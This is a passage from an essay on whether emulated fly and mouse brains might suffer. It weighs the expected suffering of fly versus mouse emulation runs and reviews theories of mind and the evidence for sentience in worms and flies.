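Any factor with the same value at both stages cancels out of this ratio. T and s cancel if runs last equally long and produce the same share of each animal's maximum. So does q, if an emulated fly is as likely to share a fly's sentience as an emulated mouse is to share a mouse's. Two people who put the chance that emulations can feel anything at 1 per cent and 90 per cent should therefore agree about which plan involves less suffering, even though the first should expect much less suffering from either plan.

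That leaves p and w. The illustrative probabilities of 0.3 for flies and 0.95 for mice are close to Duffy's medians for fruit flies and for the large mammals she studied, which were 0.973 for pigs and 0.945 for cows. She did not estimate mice. Dividing 0.95 by 0.3 gives about 3.17, and dividing that by a fly's capacity to suffer relative to a mouse's gives the break-even point:

- If a fly's capacity is 0.002 of a mouse's, roughly the ratio of their neuron counts, one saved mouse run offsets about 1,580 fly runs.
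- If it is 0.01, one saved mouse run offsets about 317.
- If the capacities are equal, it offsets about 3.

Using Duffy's means instead of her medians would lower each of these figures by about a third.

With 10,000 fly runs, the laboratory in the example would have to avoid at least 7 of its 1,000 mouse runs in the first case and 32 in the second. Both seem achievable if working on flies teaches anything useful about mice. In the third case it would have to avoid more than 3,000 mouse runs, which is impossible because it planned only 1,000.

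Making each run less painful reduces total suffering, just as doing fewer runs does. If the fly stage leads to methods that reduce the average share of suffering in 1,000 mouse runs from 0.4 to 0.3, it prevents as much suffering as cutting 250 of those runs would.

The calculation changes if success with flies makes a mouse project more likely, as Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to. Suppose the chance of a mouse stage is 50 per cent without the fly work and 80 per cent with it, and that lessons from flies would cut the mouse stage from 1,000 runs to 800. The expected number of mouse runs then rises from 500 to 640, and expected suffering, including that of the flies, rises from 475 minutes to 638. The fly stage would lower the total only if the chance of a mouse project stayed below about 59 per cent. If emulated flies instead showed convincing signs of distress, and the laboratory gave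 up its plans for mice, the fly stage could prevent far more suffering than better methods would.

### Whether such soft numbers can be multiplied

Many people will object that these probabilities are too uncertain to multiply, and Duffy's work gives them good reason to. She began with three colleagues' estimates of how likely each animal is to be sentient, then adjusted them according to whether the animal shows certain behaviours more often than unconscious processes in humans do. She used an exponent of one quarter to limit the size of the adjustment, but calls this choice "somewhat arbitrary" and says that one half or one sixth would have been equally justified. She also counted behaviours that nobody had studied in an animal as absent, which lowers the scores of less-studied species.

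In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) says there is no agreement on precise probabilities for such cases. He also doubts that anyone can justify a particular exchange rate between species. He asks whether a year of a dog's wellbeing is worth the same as a year of a human's, or seven times as much, and finds too little reason to prefer one rule over another. He argues that experts who choose a rate anyway impose their own values and present them as measurements. He would have panels of ordinary citizens weigh the conflicting values, using cost-benefit analyses as one source of advice. Elected representatives could then adopt, amend or overturn their recommendations.

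Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About* argues that how much something suffers, unlike an object's mass, is not definite but depends partly on what people choose to count as suffering. If so, no experiment could settle the value of w for a fly.

Large numbers add a further difficulty. Schukraft imagines someone who would save one child rather than a trillion ants, but who comes to think there is a small chance that ants feel pain. Multiplying that chance by the number of ants may make ants the more important cause. Plants may matter even more, since there are so many of them that almost any probability above zero is enough. Schukraft writes that lowering the probability until the conclusion goes away "feels like cheating", though he also thinks that an absurd enough conclusion can be a reason to reject the theory behind it. This problem is less serious for flies than for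 worms, because a probability of 0.3 is not remote, and people routinely take precautions against much less likely harms.

The best reply to these objections is that the formula is useful even without reliable inputs, because it shows which unknown matters most. The table gives the number of fly runs offset by each mouse run avoided, with the mouse's probability of sentience fixed at 0.95. The fly's lowest and highest probabilities are the 5th and 95th percentiles of Duffy's estimates for fruit flies.

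| Fly's capacity to suffer, relative to a mouse's | Fly sentience 0.067 | Fly sentience 0.3 | Fly sentience 0.919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 7,090 | 1,580 | 517 |
| 0.01 | 1,420 | 317 | 103 |
| 1 | 14 | 3 | 1 |

The answer changes about 14-fold across a row and 500-fold down a column, so better evidence about how intensely flies can suffer would help more than better evidence about whether they are sentient. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Discussions of p sentience of small animals miss the point* recommends the same priority for animal welfare in general, and would assume that all animals are sentient.

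A decision also doesn't always require a precise value. If a laboratory expected to make 100 fly runs for each mouse run it saved, and accepted the 0.3 and 0.95, it would only need to judge whether a fly's capacity to suffer is above or below about 0.03 of a mouse's. At two fly runs per mouse run saved, the fly stage reduces suffering even if the capacities are equal. At 10,000, it increases suffering in every cell of the table. Someone who thinks the exchange rate is a choice can also use this kind of threshold to see which choices would favour the fly stage. The threshold could also be given to one of Birch's panels as advice, with the value judgement made explicit.

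Decision-makers may still reject expected value as a rule for choosing, perhaps because they care more about avoiding the worst outcomes. The table also assumes that q cancels. It might not, because early fly emulations might be much cruder than the later mouse emulations, and so less likely to feel anything. If an emulated fly were only a tenth as likely as an emulated mouse to share its animal's sentience, every figure in the table would be ten times higher.

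## Whether an emulation would share its animal's sentience

An emulated fly could suffer only if software can feel anything at all, and if this particular software reproduces whatever does the feeling in a fly. The factor q, the probability that an emulation is sentient if its animal is, therefore has two parts:

q = a × b

Here a is the probability that some computer program could be sentient, and b is the probability that, if so, a given model has the features sentience requires. Philosophers argue mostly about a. It is presumably the same for a fly model as for a mouse model, so it cancels when a laboratory compares the two. But b depends on how much of the animal a model reproduces, which may differ greatly between them.

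### Functionalism and its rivals

Functionalists think that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. A belief, for example, is a state that is caused by perception, combines with desires to produce action and serves as a premise in reasoning. This description doesn't mention neurons, so a silicon brain could have beliefs if its parts interacted in the right way. Pain may also be defined by its role. Damage triggers it, and it makes an animal withdraw, guard the injury and avoid the cause in future. If pain is defined this way, software that reproduced all the relevant interactions would be in pain.

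Functionalism is stricter than behaviourism, the view that having a mind consists in behaving in certain ways. The philosopher Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that behaviourists set no conditions on what happens inside a system, so they must grant mental states to some things that functionalists exclude. Birch describes a robotic patient at Imperial College London that makes pained faces when trainee doctors press too hard. The robot simply converts pressure into a programmed expression, and he says no credible theory implies that this is enough for pain.

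Functionalists disagree about which level of detail in the brain's organisation matters for sentience. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes, such as memory, reasoning and the control of movement. A program might do this without modelling any neurons. Other functionalists think the activity of individual neurons matters, or even the chemistry inside them.

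Block himself favours a biological theory, on which consciousness depends on how real neurons pass information between electrical and chemical forms. Some philosophers and neuroscientists link feeling to metabolism instead. They think feelings arise from how an organism regulates the constant self-maintenance that keeps its cells alive, and a program has no such process to regulate. Supporters of integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi devised, think consciousness requires a system's physical parts to affect one another in a particular way. On their view, an ordinary computer would be no more conscious when emulating a mouse brain than when running a spreadsheet, but a machine with circuits physically arranged like neurons might be conscious.

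| What sentience might require | Do present fly models have it? | Would a faithful emulation on an ordinary computer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale organisation, such as a global workspace | Probably not | Yes, if the animal has it |
| The wiring and activity of neurons | In part | Yes |
| Chemical interactions in and around neurons | Hardly at all | Only if the modellers include them |
| Biological material or metabolism | No | No |
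| A brain-like physical causal structure | No | No |

Critics of functionalism argue that an emulated brain need not feel anything, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Functionalists answer that a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and that pain may be more like a calculation than a storm. An experiment seems unlikely to settle this, because a faithful emulation of a mouse would behave like a mouse on either view.

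### Mandelbaum's case against emulation

The philosopher Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, accepts for the sake of argument that the mind is entirely physical, then asks whether copying a brain's wiring would copy its mind. He gives little weight to the objection that minds need bodies, since anyone who could copy a whole brain could add a simulated body and surroundings. His main objection is that a wiring diagram leaves out too much, including dopamine, serotonin and many other chemicals that can silence a circuit or change how its neurons fire. In the worm, these chemicals act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can quickly make a person sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing any connections.

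Mandelbaum thinks this leaves defenders of emulation with an awkward choice. They can accept the biological theory, in which case no ordinary program could be conscious. Or they can remain functionalists but look for the organisation that matters for consciousness below the level of the neuron, perhaps down to single molecules. Emulation might then need more data than anyone could collect.

He also reports one of Block's arguments for the biological theory, based on a memory experiment. People who glimpse 12 letters in three rows of four can name only three or four of them. But if the experimenter points to any row after the glimpse, they can name three or four letters from that row. Block infers that people consciously see all 12 letters but can report only a few, so being conscious can't just mean being available for report. This is at most an objection to theories such as the global workspace.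 Experience might still depend on patterns of activity in the visual system, which a program could reproduce. Mandelbaum doesn't claim that the biological theory is true, only that nobody has ruled it out.

His evidence about brain chemistry is a good argument against copying the wiring alone. It is a weaker argument against emulation, because the experts at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop already thought that an emulation might have to include chemical concentrations. A program can calculate how dopamine changes a neuron's firing, just as it can calculate the effect of a synapse. So the evidence shows that chemistry matters to the mind, but not that the chemicals have to be real. It is still a good reason to give wiring-only models a low b. Drugs that act on these chemicals change mood and motivation, so a model that leaves the chemicals out may lack whatever makes experiences good or bad.

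Mandelbaum also suggests that an emulation without consciousness might have no desires, and so might do nothing on its own. If he were right, an emulated fly would show that it had feelings by looking for food. This seems doubtful, because if the program makes the motor neurons fire correctly, the virtual legs will move whether or not the fly feels anything.

### Sandberg's rule

People who can't settle these questions can follow Sandberg's rule of treating an emulated animal like the real one. In the talk that Gizmodo reported, he suggested presuming that an emulation may share the mental processes of "what you're trying to emulate". His reasoning starts from his definition of an emulation, which Chomanski quotes, as software with essentially the same internal causal structure as the original brain. If functionalism is true, such software has the original's experiences too. We cannot know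 whether it does, and Sandberg (2015) concludes in *How much should we care for virtual mice?* that we should be safe rather than sorry.

Uncertainty alone can't justify this precaution, since we can't be certain that thermostats feel nothing either. The case for an emulation is stronger because it shares a causal structure with an animal that probably has feelings, and one of the main theories of mind implies that this structure is enough to produce them. Chomanski also quotes Tyler Bancroft's related argument that brain cells obey the laws of physics, so mathematics can describe them to any precision and a computer can reproduce their activity. Bancroft concludes only that we must consider the possibility that such a simulation is conscious. He is right not to conclude more, because a computer can also simulate a storm without producing wind or rain.

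According to Chomanski, Sandberg listed functionalism among the assumptions that emulation research might test. An emulation that behaved like its animal would show that a computer can reproduce the workings of that brain, and that modellers can leave out the smallest details. But it would not show whether the emulation felt anything.

The rule is fairly easy to follow when deciding how to treat an emulated mouse that already exists. It is less helpful for choosing between experiments, because it treats q as 1. Suppose a laboratory could replace 100 painful experiments on living mice with 1,000 equally painful emulation runs. If q is 1, the runs are ten times as bad as the experiments. If q is 0.05, they are half as bad in expectation, so a laboratory that followed the rule would keep using living mice and cause twice the expected suffering.

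The rule is also vague about crude models. Taken literally, "what you're trying to emulate" would include any program meant to copy a fly. Sandberg defines emulation much more narrowly, and his reasoning applies only to models that meet his definition.

### Birch's argument from behaviour

Birch asks when an emulation would become a "sentience candidate", his term for a system that, on the evidence, could realistically be sentient and for which people can design precautions. He already counts adult insects, zebrafish and mice as candidates, partly because of their behavior. Insects, for instance, may tend their wounds or avoid places where they were harmed.

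Suppose a complete, neuron-by-neuron emulation of one of these animals, in a virtual world or a robot, behaves as the animal does. Sentience might still depend on something very small that the modellers could leave out without affecting behaviour. But Birch thinks it is a realistic possibility that by copying everything the behaviour requires, they have also copied sentience. A realistic possibility of sentience was enough to make the animal a candidate, so the emulation must be one too.

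Anyone who takes functionalism seriously will find this hard to reject. It leaves open how probable sentience is, and requires researchers only to consider which precautions would be proportionate. Birch thinks a moratorium on neuron-by-neuron emulation of sentience candidates is worth discussing, and sees little commercial value in the work it would stop. But the moratorium would also stop research that might replace experiments on living animals, so he wants people to consider milder measures such as licensing.

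Birch also thinks that emulations are easier to assess than chatbots. A chatbot has learned from human descriptions of feelings, so it can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any. He calls this the gaming problem. Fish and insects don't raise it because they don't know what people find convincing, and he argues that neuron-by-neuron emulations don't raise it either. He therefore thinks researchers should take such an emulation's behaviour at face value.

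The argument doesn't cover failed runs. An emulated mouse that had constant seizures or lacked a simulated body would not behave like a mouse, but it might still suffer. Birch would hardly take its lack of normal behaviour as proof that it felt nothing. His book opens with Kate Bainbridge, who was unresponsive for about five months after a brain inflammation. She later described the fear and pain of having her mouth suctioned while staff presumed she was unconscious. Sandberg did consider defective copies, at least of humans. He told Live Science that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations, which we would have a duty to look after.

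It would be sensible to extend Birch's argument to a failed emulation run whenever a successful one would be a candidate for sentience, because a few wrong synapse strengths could ruin the emulated animal's behaviour while leaving most of its brain's organisation intact.

### The digital sphinx

Behaviour can also mislead in the other direction. Two weeks after Eon Systems announced its virtual fly, Brunton and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that a simulated fly could walk using a network built from the wiring of the worm's 302 neurons. The wiring data don't include how each neuron responds to its inputs, so the researchers filled in those rules themselves and then kept the network fixed.

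The simulated fly body sent sensory information to the worm network. A second network, which corresponds to nothing in either animal, converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. The researchers trained this second network by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and adjusts towards those that earn a higher reward. The network earned rewards for matching the movements of real walking flies. After training, the "sphinx" walked realistically.

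A worm has no legs, so its wiring is very unlikely to contain a plan for walking on six. Brunton and colleagues point out that all the learning took place in the second network, and argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's. They compare their model to reservoir computing, in which a fixed network turns inputs into a wide variety of signals and engineers train only the part that converts those signals into outputs.

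Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus similarly said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network might make the body of Eon's fly walk if someone connected it in the same way. Philip Shiu of Eon agreed that the model was not a full copy of a fly, and said he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

The journal eLife published the sphinx paper with three reviews in August 2026. The reviewers welcomed its warning but thought the experiment proved less than it seemed to. One objected that Brunton and colleagues had not tested whether the fly still walked with a random network, or with the worm's connections shuffled. Without such a test, their claim that the worm's wiring was unnecessary is plausible but unproven. The same reviewer noted that a short stretch of walking may be easy to imitate, and that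 any model with enough adjustable values could mislead people in this way, however its makers fit it to data.

Another reviewer observed that worms crawl with a rhythmic motion, so the worm network may have supplied a rhythm useful for walking. The third reviewer agreed, and suspected that visual navigation would be much harder to get from a worm's brain. This reviewer also asked whether the researchers could have told from the results alone that their model was meaningless if they hadn't known the brain was a worm's. The paper doesn't answer this question, which matters a great deal for emulation because someone who puts a slightly wrong fly brain into a fly body won't have such an obvious clue that the model is wrong.

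The sphinx shows that Birch was too quick to exempt connectome models from the gaming problem. Training rewarded the sphinx for looking like a fly, much as a chatbot learns to write like a person. With recordings of flies tending wounds, a team might train a similar model to tend virtual wounds. This does not refute Birch's argument, which applies only to neuron-by-neuron emulations, because nobody emulated the fly's neurons here.

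Behaviour is therefore evidence of sentience only if the emulated neurons produce it. Researchers could check this by shuffling the wiring to see whether the behaviour disappears, and by testing behaviour the emulation wasn't trained on. Learned behaviour would be an especially good test. To avoid a place where it was harmed, an animal must remember the harm, and the fixed worm network has no obvious way to store a lasting memory.

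Shiu's original brain model does better on these checks. He and his colleagues predicted feeding and grooming responses from the fly's wiring with one fitted constant and without rewarding the model for behaving like a fly. But those responses are poor evidence of feeling, because simple reflexes might explain them.

### Whether present fly models feel anything

After Google and Janelia released the male fly's wiring in September 2026, people posted videos of virtual flies playing *Doom* and the virtual-reality rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Others had them work in *Minecraft* or trade cryptocurrency. Some viewers were uneasy, and one Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) replied that nobody had uploaded a fly and that "virtual fly brains are not conscious".

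Mineault's reasons are mostly about engineering. In most of the demonstrations whose code he could find, signals do not travel all the way from the senses through the fly's wiring to movement. The maker of the *Beat Saber* fly said it had overlearned a single track and couldn't play others, which suggests it makes little use of what it sees. Other people trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, or trained through the connectome itself. Mineault says the connectome is "beside the point" in such projects, as it was in the sphinx.

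He is surely right that these models are not copies of flies. Shiu's model, the simplest of the serious ones, gives every neuron the same threshold, resting voltage and response time, whereas real neurons vary widely. Even Eon's version has few working senses and cannot learn to avoid harm as a real insect can. Both models leave out most of the chemistry of mood and motivation. Neither Sandberg's reasoning nor Birch's gives us grounds to treat them as we would a fly.

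These emulated flies could still feel something, because a bad copy of a fly might have experiences quite unlike a fly's. Birch reports that the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau accepts that, on his own theory of consciousness, "very simple computer programs and robots may be conscious". But that would be a reason to worry about a great deal of software, and having a fly's wiring adds little to it. A very low probability of sentience seems more reasonable than Mineault's flat denial, though the practical difference is small. The uneasy viewers were probably wrong about these flies, but the same treatment would be harder to defend if the models became much more faithful.

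### Partial models, and which animals carry the risk first

A partial model might have fainter feelings than the whole animal, or it might have none until somebody adds a crucial part. Even in the second case, a partial model carries some of the risk, because we are unsure which part is crucial. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that no program can feel anything, a 10 per cent chance that wiring and spikes are enough, and a 40 per cent chance that a model also needs chemicals such as dopamine. This person's q is 0.1 for a model with only wiring and spikes, and 0.5 for one that also includes the chemicals. The simpler model carries a fifth of the fuller model's risk, even though it would feel either just as much or nothing.

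A partial model's size is a poor guide to its risk. Birch proposes that lab-grown human brain tissue should count as a sentience candidate once it has a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that controls arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. By that standard, the simulations of the mouse cortex and the human cerebellum lack a crucial part, the brainstem, despite having millions or billions of neurons. A whole-brain model of a zebrafish larva would include one, even though it would have far fewer neurons overall.

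The first high-fidelity emulations will probably be of small nervous systems, because these are easier to record. Even emulating the worm will require detail below the level of the neuron. Birch describes a worm neuron that helps the animal steer towards a smell by combining the position of its head, tracked in one part of the axon, with the strength of the smell, tracked in another. But he does not yet consider the worm a sentience candidate, so a perfect emulation of it would not be one either. The first emulation with a substantial risk of suffering is more likely to be of a fly or a fish.

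If faithful fly emulations arrive while mouse models are still crude, the case for starting with flies weakens. In the earlier example, where a fly can suffer a hundredth as intensely as a mouse, one avoided mouse run offset about 317 fly runs, assuming q was the same for both. If q is 0.5 for the flies and 0.1 for the mice, one avoided mouse run offsets only about 63. The figure returns to 317 once the mouse models are equally faithful, so lessons from flies prevent more expected suffering if they help avoid later mouse runs than if they help avoid the crude early ones.

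The public may be slow to notice the change in risk. Emulated animals can't pass any test that depends on language, and Birch expects people to dismiss their possible sentience, as many have long dismissed the sentience of living insects.

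## Evidence of sentience in worms and flies

Flies can't report what they feel, so any estimate of p, the probability that an animal is sentient, depends on indirect evidence. Much of this evidence concerns responses to harm. In *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023) distinguish nociception, the nervous system's detection of damaging stimuli, from pain, which is an unpleasant experience. Nociception can occur without pain. For example, a person with a severed spinal cord may pull a leg away from a pinprick without feeling it.

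Researchers infer pain in animals much as people infer it in one another, through what Schukraft calls inference to the best explanation. If someone cuts a hand, cries out and bandages it, they are probably in pain, because pain explains this behaviour better than the alternatives. The same reasoning applies to an animal that behaves similarly, unless some other fact about the animal undermines it. Many scientists once thought that the lack of a neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, was such a fact. Schukraft considers this harder to defend now, partly because even humans may not need a neocortex to be conscious. Differences in anatomy also complicate the comparison. For example, an insect in pain could not grimace, because its outer shell is rigid.

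The case for sentience is strongest for mammals, whose brains and behaviour are most like ours. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, launched by a group of scientists and philosophers in April 2024, finds strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and a "realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates. *Phenomenal interface theory*, a 2025 paper, quotes the declaration's list of these invertebrates: "at minimum, cephalopod molluscs, decapod crustaceans and insects". Cephalopods include octopuses, and decapods include crabs. A similar declaration made in Cambridge in 2012 named octopuses but not insects. Neither list includes nematodes, the group of worms to which *C. elegans* belongs.

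Both declarations are about consciousness, which is broader than sentience. An animal that saw colours but never felt good or bad would be conscious but couldn't suffer.

### Eight markers

In 2021, Birch and several colleagues drew up eight criteria for sentience as part of a review of octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The British government used the review in deciding which animals to protect. Meeting a criterion makes sentience more likely but does not prove it.

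| Marker | What it requires | *C. elegans* |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Neurons that respond to damaging stimuli | Yes |
| Integrative brain regions | Areas that combine information from several senses | Disputed |
| Integrated nociception | Pathways from the nociceptors to those areas | Disputed |
| Response to painkillers | Drugs or the body's own chemicals alter the response to harm | Yes |
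| Trade-offs | The animal weighs harm against reward | Disputed |
| Flexible self-protection | The animal tends or guards an injury | Not shown |
| Associative learning | The animal learns to avoid what it associates with harm | Yes, in simple forms |
| Seeking painkillers | The animal values a painkiller when it is injured | Not shown |

If an animal clearly meets three or four of the criteria, that counts as "substantial" evidence of sentience. Meeting five or six counts as "strong" evidence.

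Pain markers borrowed from mammals need care when applied to worms and flies. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine (2020), in *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain*, gives the example of the rat grimace scale, which laboratories use to score a rat's pain from its eyes, nose, cheeks and whiskers. If rats can feel pain, the scale is a good way to tell when they do. But the grimace is much like a reflex, so it is poor evidence that rats can feel pain at all.

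### What the worm can do

*C. elegans* has only 302 neurons but a surprising range of behaviour. It backs away from harmful heat and chemicals, and Irvine cites an experiment in which morphine made it less likely to avoid high temperatures. In another experiment, worms that had encountered a smell in a harshly acidic environment avoided that smell for up to 24 hours, a long time for an animal that lives two or three weeks. Whether a worm crosses a strip of toxic copper to reach an attractive smell depends on the strength of each, and a hungry enough worm will cross a surface that dries it out.

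Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023) conclude in *What if worms were sentient?* that the worm meets five of the eight criteria: nociceptors, integrative brain regions, response to drugs, trade-offs and associative learning. That would match the score that led the British government to protect crabs and lobsters. Birch, who helped write the criteria, doubts that the worm meets any except the one for nociceptors. The worm's score therefore depends heavily on how strictly the judges read each criterion.

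The argument is mainly about trade-offs, because biologists know which neurons produce them. Zalucki and colleagues don't believe that worms are sentient, but they assumed it for the sake of argument and looked for the neurons that would have to produce the experience. A worm tolerates or avoids an unpleasant smell depending on how hungry it is, and this trade-off turned out to need only two kinds of sensory neuron and three kinds of neuron between those and the motor neurons. Similar circuits exist in the human spinal cord and retina, which they say are neither necessary nor sufficient for experience. They conclude that trade-offs are not a sign of experience in worms.

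They also question whether experience explains any behaviour once scientists have described the neurons responsible. This goes too far, because a sufficiently detailed map of the neurons would presumably account for human behaviour too, and humans do feel pain.

Birch distinguishes between trade-offs by how the animal makes them. When a hungry worm crosses the dry surface, hunger has probably weakened its detection of the threat through a single inhibitory connection, so the worm isn't comparing thirst with food. Bumblebees make a more demanding kind of trade-off. In an experiment by Matilda Gibbons and colleagues, they chose between heated pads that gave access to sugar solution, and accepted a hotter pad when they expected a sweeter solution. They chose before reaching the pad, so they seem to have represented both the heat and the reward in advance. Brown and Birch, in *When and why are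 motivational trade-offs evidence of pain*, likewise argue that both the kind of trade-off and the neural mechanism behind it matter.

### Can a worm discredit a marker?

Irvine uses *C. elegans* to test 14 widely used criteria for pain. She assumes that the worm is not conscious, so any criterion it meets can't be enough to show that an animal feels pain. Responses to painkillers, stress reactions and long-lasting avoidance all fail this test in their usual form. She accepts only one criterion without qualification, learning to avoid a place associated with harm, because it suggests that the animal has a spatial model of its surroundings. Goldfish can learn to stay out of the part of a tank where they received shocks, whereas the worm in the acid experiment only had to move away from a smell.

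Irvine finds the evidence of pain in hermit crabs fairly convincing because they examine a new shell with several senses and compare it with the one they have. She wants researchers to look for complex learning and decisions of this kind, which are signs of consciousness in general, and she isn't trying to show that few animals feel pain.

The weak point is her assumption about the worm, which she admits may beg the question. But the argument survives in a milder form if the worm is only probably not sentient. The strength of a marker depends on how much more common it is among sentient species than among others:

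odds after = odds before × (share of sentient species with the marker ÷ share of other species with it)

Someone might give flies a 10 per cent chance of sentience, or odds of 1 to 9, and expect 90 per cent of sentient species and 30 per cent of non-sentient species to make trade-offs. Finding that flies make trade-offs would triple the odds to 1 to 3, a probability of 25 per cent. If evidence from the worm then convinced this person that 80 per cent of non-sentient species would make trade-offs, the same finding about flies would raise the probability from 10 per cent to only about 11 per cent.

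The philosopher Kristin Andrews drew the opposite lesson in 2024. She pointed out that, even without trade-offs, worms meet enough of the British criteria to count as showing substantial evidence of sentience. She proposed that scientists presume all animals are conscious and investigate how their experiences differ. Her position has some merit, because Irvine's test could never identify a worm as sentient, since any marker the worm passed would be removed from the list. But a presumption is a way of organising research. It provides no new evidence about worms and leaves open whether a conscious worm would feel anything good or bad.

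Birch takes a position between the two. He calls the worm an "investigation priority", his term for an animal that is affected by human activity and is not yet a sentience candidate, but might become one after further research. He doesn't think anyone can rule out sentience because a nervous system is small, and says he would class the worm as a sentience candidate if it really did meet many of the criteria.

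### The case from brain structure

Andrew Barron and Colin Klein distinguished insects from nematodes on other grounds in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016). They drew on the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker's theory that the basic brain structures for experience are in the midbrain, beneath the cortex. The midbrain combines sensory information with information about the body's movements and needs to produce a model of the animal in its surroundings, which helps the animal decide what to do next. Barron and Klein argued that such a model is sufficient for experience, and that structures in the insect brain, particularly the central complex, produce a similar one.

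In their view, nematodes have no such model. They respond to whatever is around them and search at random, so they can't head straight for a place where they once found food. Zalucki and colleagues reply that worms can learn to find food in a T-shaped maze and still go the right way after experimenters remove the food cues. This is evidence of memory but perhaps not of a map, since a worm could succeed by learning to turn one way when it feels the junction.

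Birch points out that the argument for insect sentience depends on functionalism about the brain's large-scale organisation, which many scientists reject. On this view, the general kind of computation the midbrain performs is enough for experience, whatever carries it out.

This assumption also affects the risk from emulation. If q is the probability that an emulation is sentient given that its animal is, the earlier comparisons mostly used the same q for flies and mice. But someone who thinks flies are sentient because of what their brains compute should expect software that does the same computation to be sentient too.

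For example, suppose someone gives this view of computation a 50 per cent chance of being right. They think that if it is right, flies have a 60 per cent chance of being sentient, and faithful emulations share their animals' sentience. If it is wrong, they think neither flies nor software can feel anything. They give mice a 95 per cent chance of being sentient either way. Then p is 0.3 for flies, as before, but q is 1 for flies and 0.5 for mice. If a fly can suffer a hundredth as intensely as a mouse, avoiding one mouse run would offset about 158 fly runs instead of 317. The difference would be smaller for someone who also thinks that sentience might depend on metabolism, which flies have and software lacks.

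### The evidence on flies

Insects may handle some injuries through local clusters of neurons, without involving the brain, and still have bad experiences of other kinds. Entomologists used to doubt that insects feel pain, for good reason. Birch recounts a 1927 article that pictured a dragonfly eating its own severed abdomen. Later observers noted that insects walk on a crushed foot with as much force as before, and that male mantises continue mating while the female eats them. But V. B. Wigglesworth, one of the scientists who described such cases, was sure that insects could feel pain from high heat.

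Some of the old observations were also incomplete. In 1984 C. H. Eisemann and colleagues wrote that they knew of no insect that protected an injured part of its body. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* has since reported that bumblebees show this sort of behaviour and that it requires the brain.

*Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) applied the eight criteria to six orders of insects. It drew on more than 350 studies, according to a summary by Barrett, Chittka and colleagues, who include most of the people who wrote the review. Adults of the order that contains flies and mosquitoes met six criteria with high or very high confidence, as did the order of cockroaches and termites. No other insect order met as many, and crabs and their relatives had met five. No insect clearly failed any criterion, though in many cases nobody had done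 the experiments that might show a failure.

This score is less independent than it looks because Birch helped write both the criteria and the review. Most of the data for each order came from one or two species, but that matters little here because *Drosophila* is by far the most studied fly. The larger problem, which Irvine raises, is that counting markers gives weak and strong ones equal weight. Meghan Barrett, who co-wrote the review, agrees that some markers count for more, including integrative brain regions. All adult insects have these regions, but Barrett cites a later paper in which Irvine concludes that the worm doesn't. That conclusion deserves some confidence because the worm's wiring map is complete.

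In 2019 Thang Khuong and colleagues removed one leg from each fly in a group, let the wounds heal and put the flies on a heated surface. The injured flies tried to escape at temperatures that uninjured flies tolerated. The injury had killed neurons in the nerve cord that normally suppress such responses. People with nerve damage can develop a similar oversensitivity, which is often very painful. But the change in the flies was in the nerve cord, and a more excitable escape reflex might explain their behaviour without any feeling. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia* reports comparable effects in ants.

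In 2015, William Gibson and colleagues tested flies for something like fear by repeatedly passing a shadow over them as they fed. The flies ran, hopped and left the food, and returned only some time after the shadow had gone. The more times it had passed, the longer they stayed away. A simple reflex would have ended with the shadow, so the flies must have entered a state that built up and then faded. Human fear builds up and fades in this way, but an unconscious state of alertness might too.

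Experimenters use judgement bias tests to look for moods. They teach an animal that one cue means reward and another means punishment, then present a cue halfway between them. Stressed animals tend to respond to the ambiguous cue as if it meant punishment. Birch notes that some biologists regard this as the best available test of mood in animals, and that several teams have found the effect in bees and fruit flies.

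The best evidence of conscious learning in flies may come from Dhruv Grover and colleagues, who in 2022 tested whether flies could connect a visual signal with an event that came after a gap in time. Humans seem to need awareness for this kind of learning, called trace conditioning. A person might learn, for instance, to blink in response to a tone that is followed a second later by a puff of air. The flies learned the connection, but a distraction during the gap disrupted their learning. They also used a different neural mechanism from the one they use when there is no gap. As Birch says, this suggests attention and working memory. No one has yet shown that flies can time their responses precisely, as mammals do.

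### New work on the fly's pain pathway

Jones, Sustar and colleagues traced a possible pain pathway from the adult fly's skin to its brain in *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila* (October 2025). They bred flies in which red light activated one chosen type of sensory neuron, and released them in an arena with two lit and two dark quarters. Activating most types of touch or position sensor made the flies pause or groom. Only one type, found across the abdomen, made them both flee and keep away from the lit quarters. These flies kept avoiding those quarters for at least 30 seconds after the light went off, and avoided them more strongly over repeated trials.

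These neurons responded when the team touched the abdomen with a 40°C probe, but not when they used a room-temperature probe or punctured the skin. This fits the old reports of insects that ignored severe wounds but reacted to heat. When the team activated the neurons in headless flies, the flies kicked and groomed but didn't run away, so the escape depends on the brain.

The team then traced the neurons' connections in existing wiring maps. About half of the neurons' synapses connect to cells that carry signals up to the brain, compared with less than 30 per cent for the touch and leg-position sensors. Activating one group of these ascending cells made the flies jump. Activating another group, which connects to parts of the brain involved in learning from bad experiences, produced the lasting avoidance.

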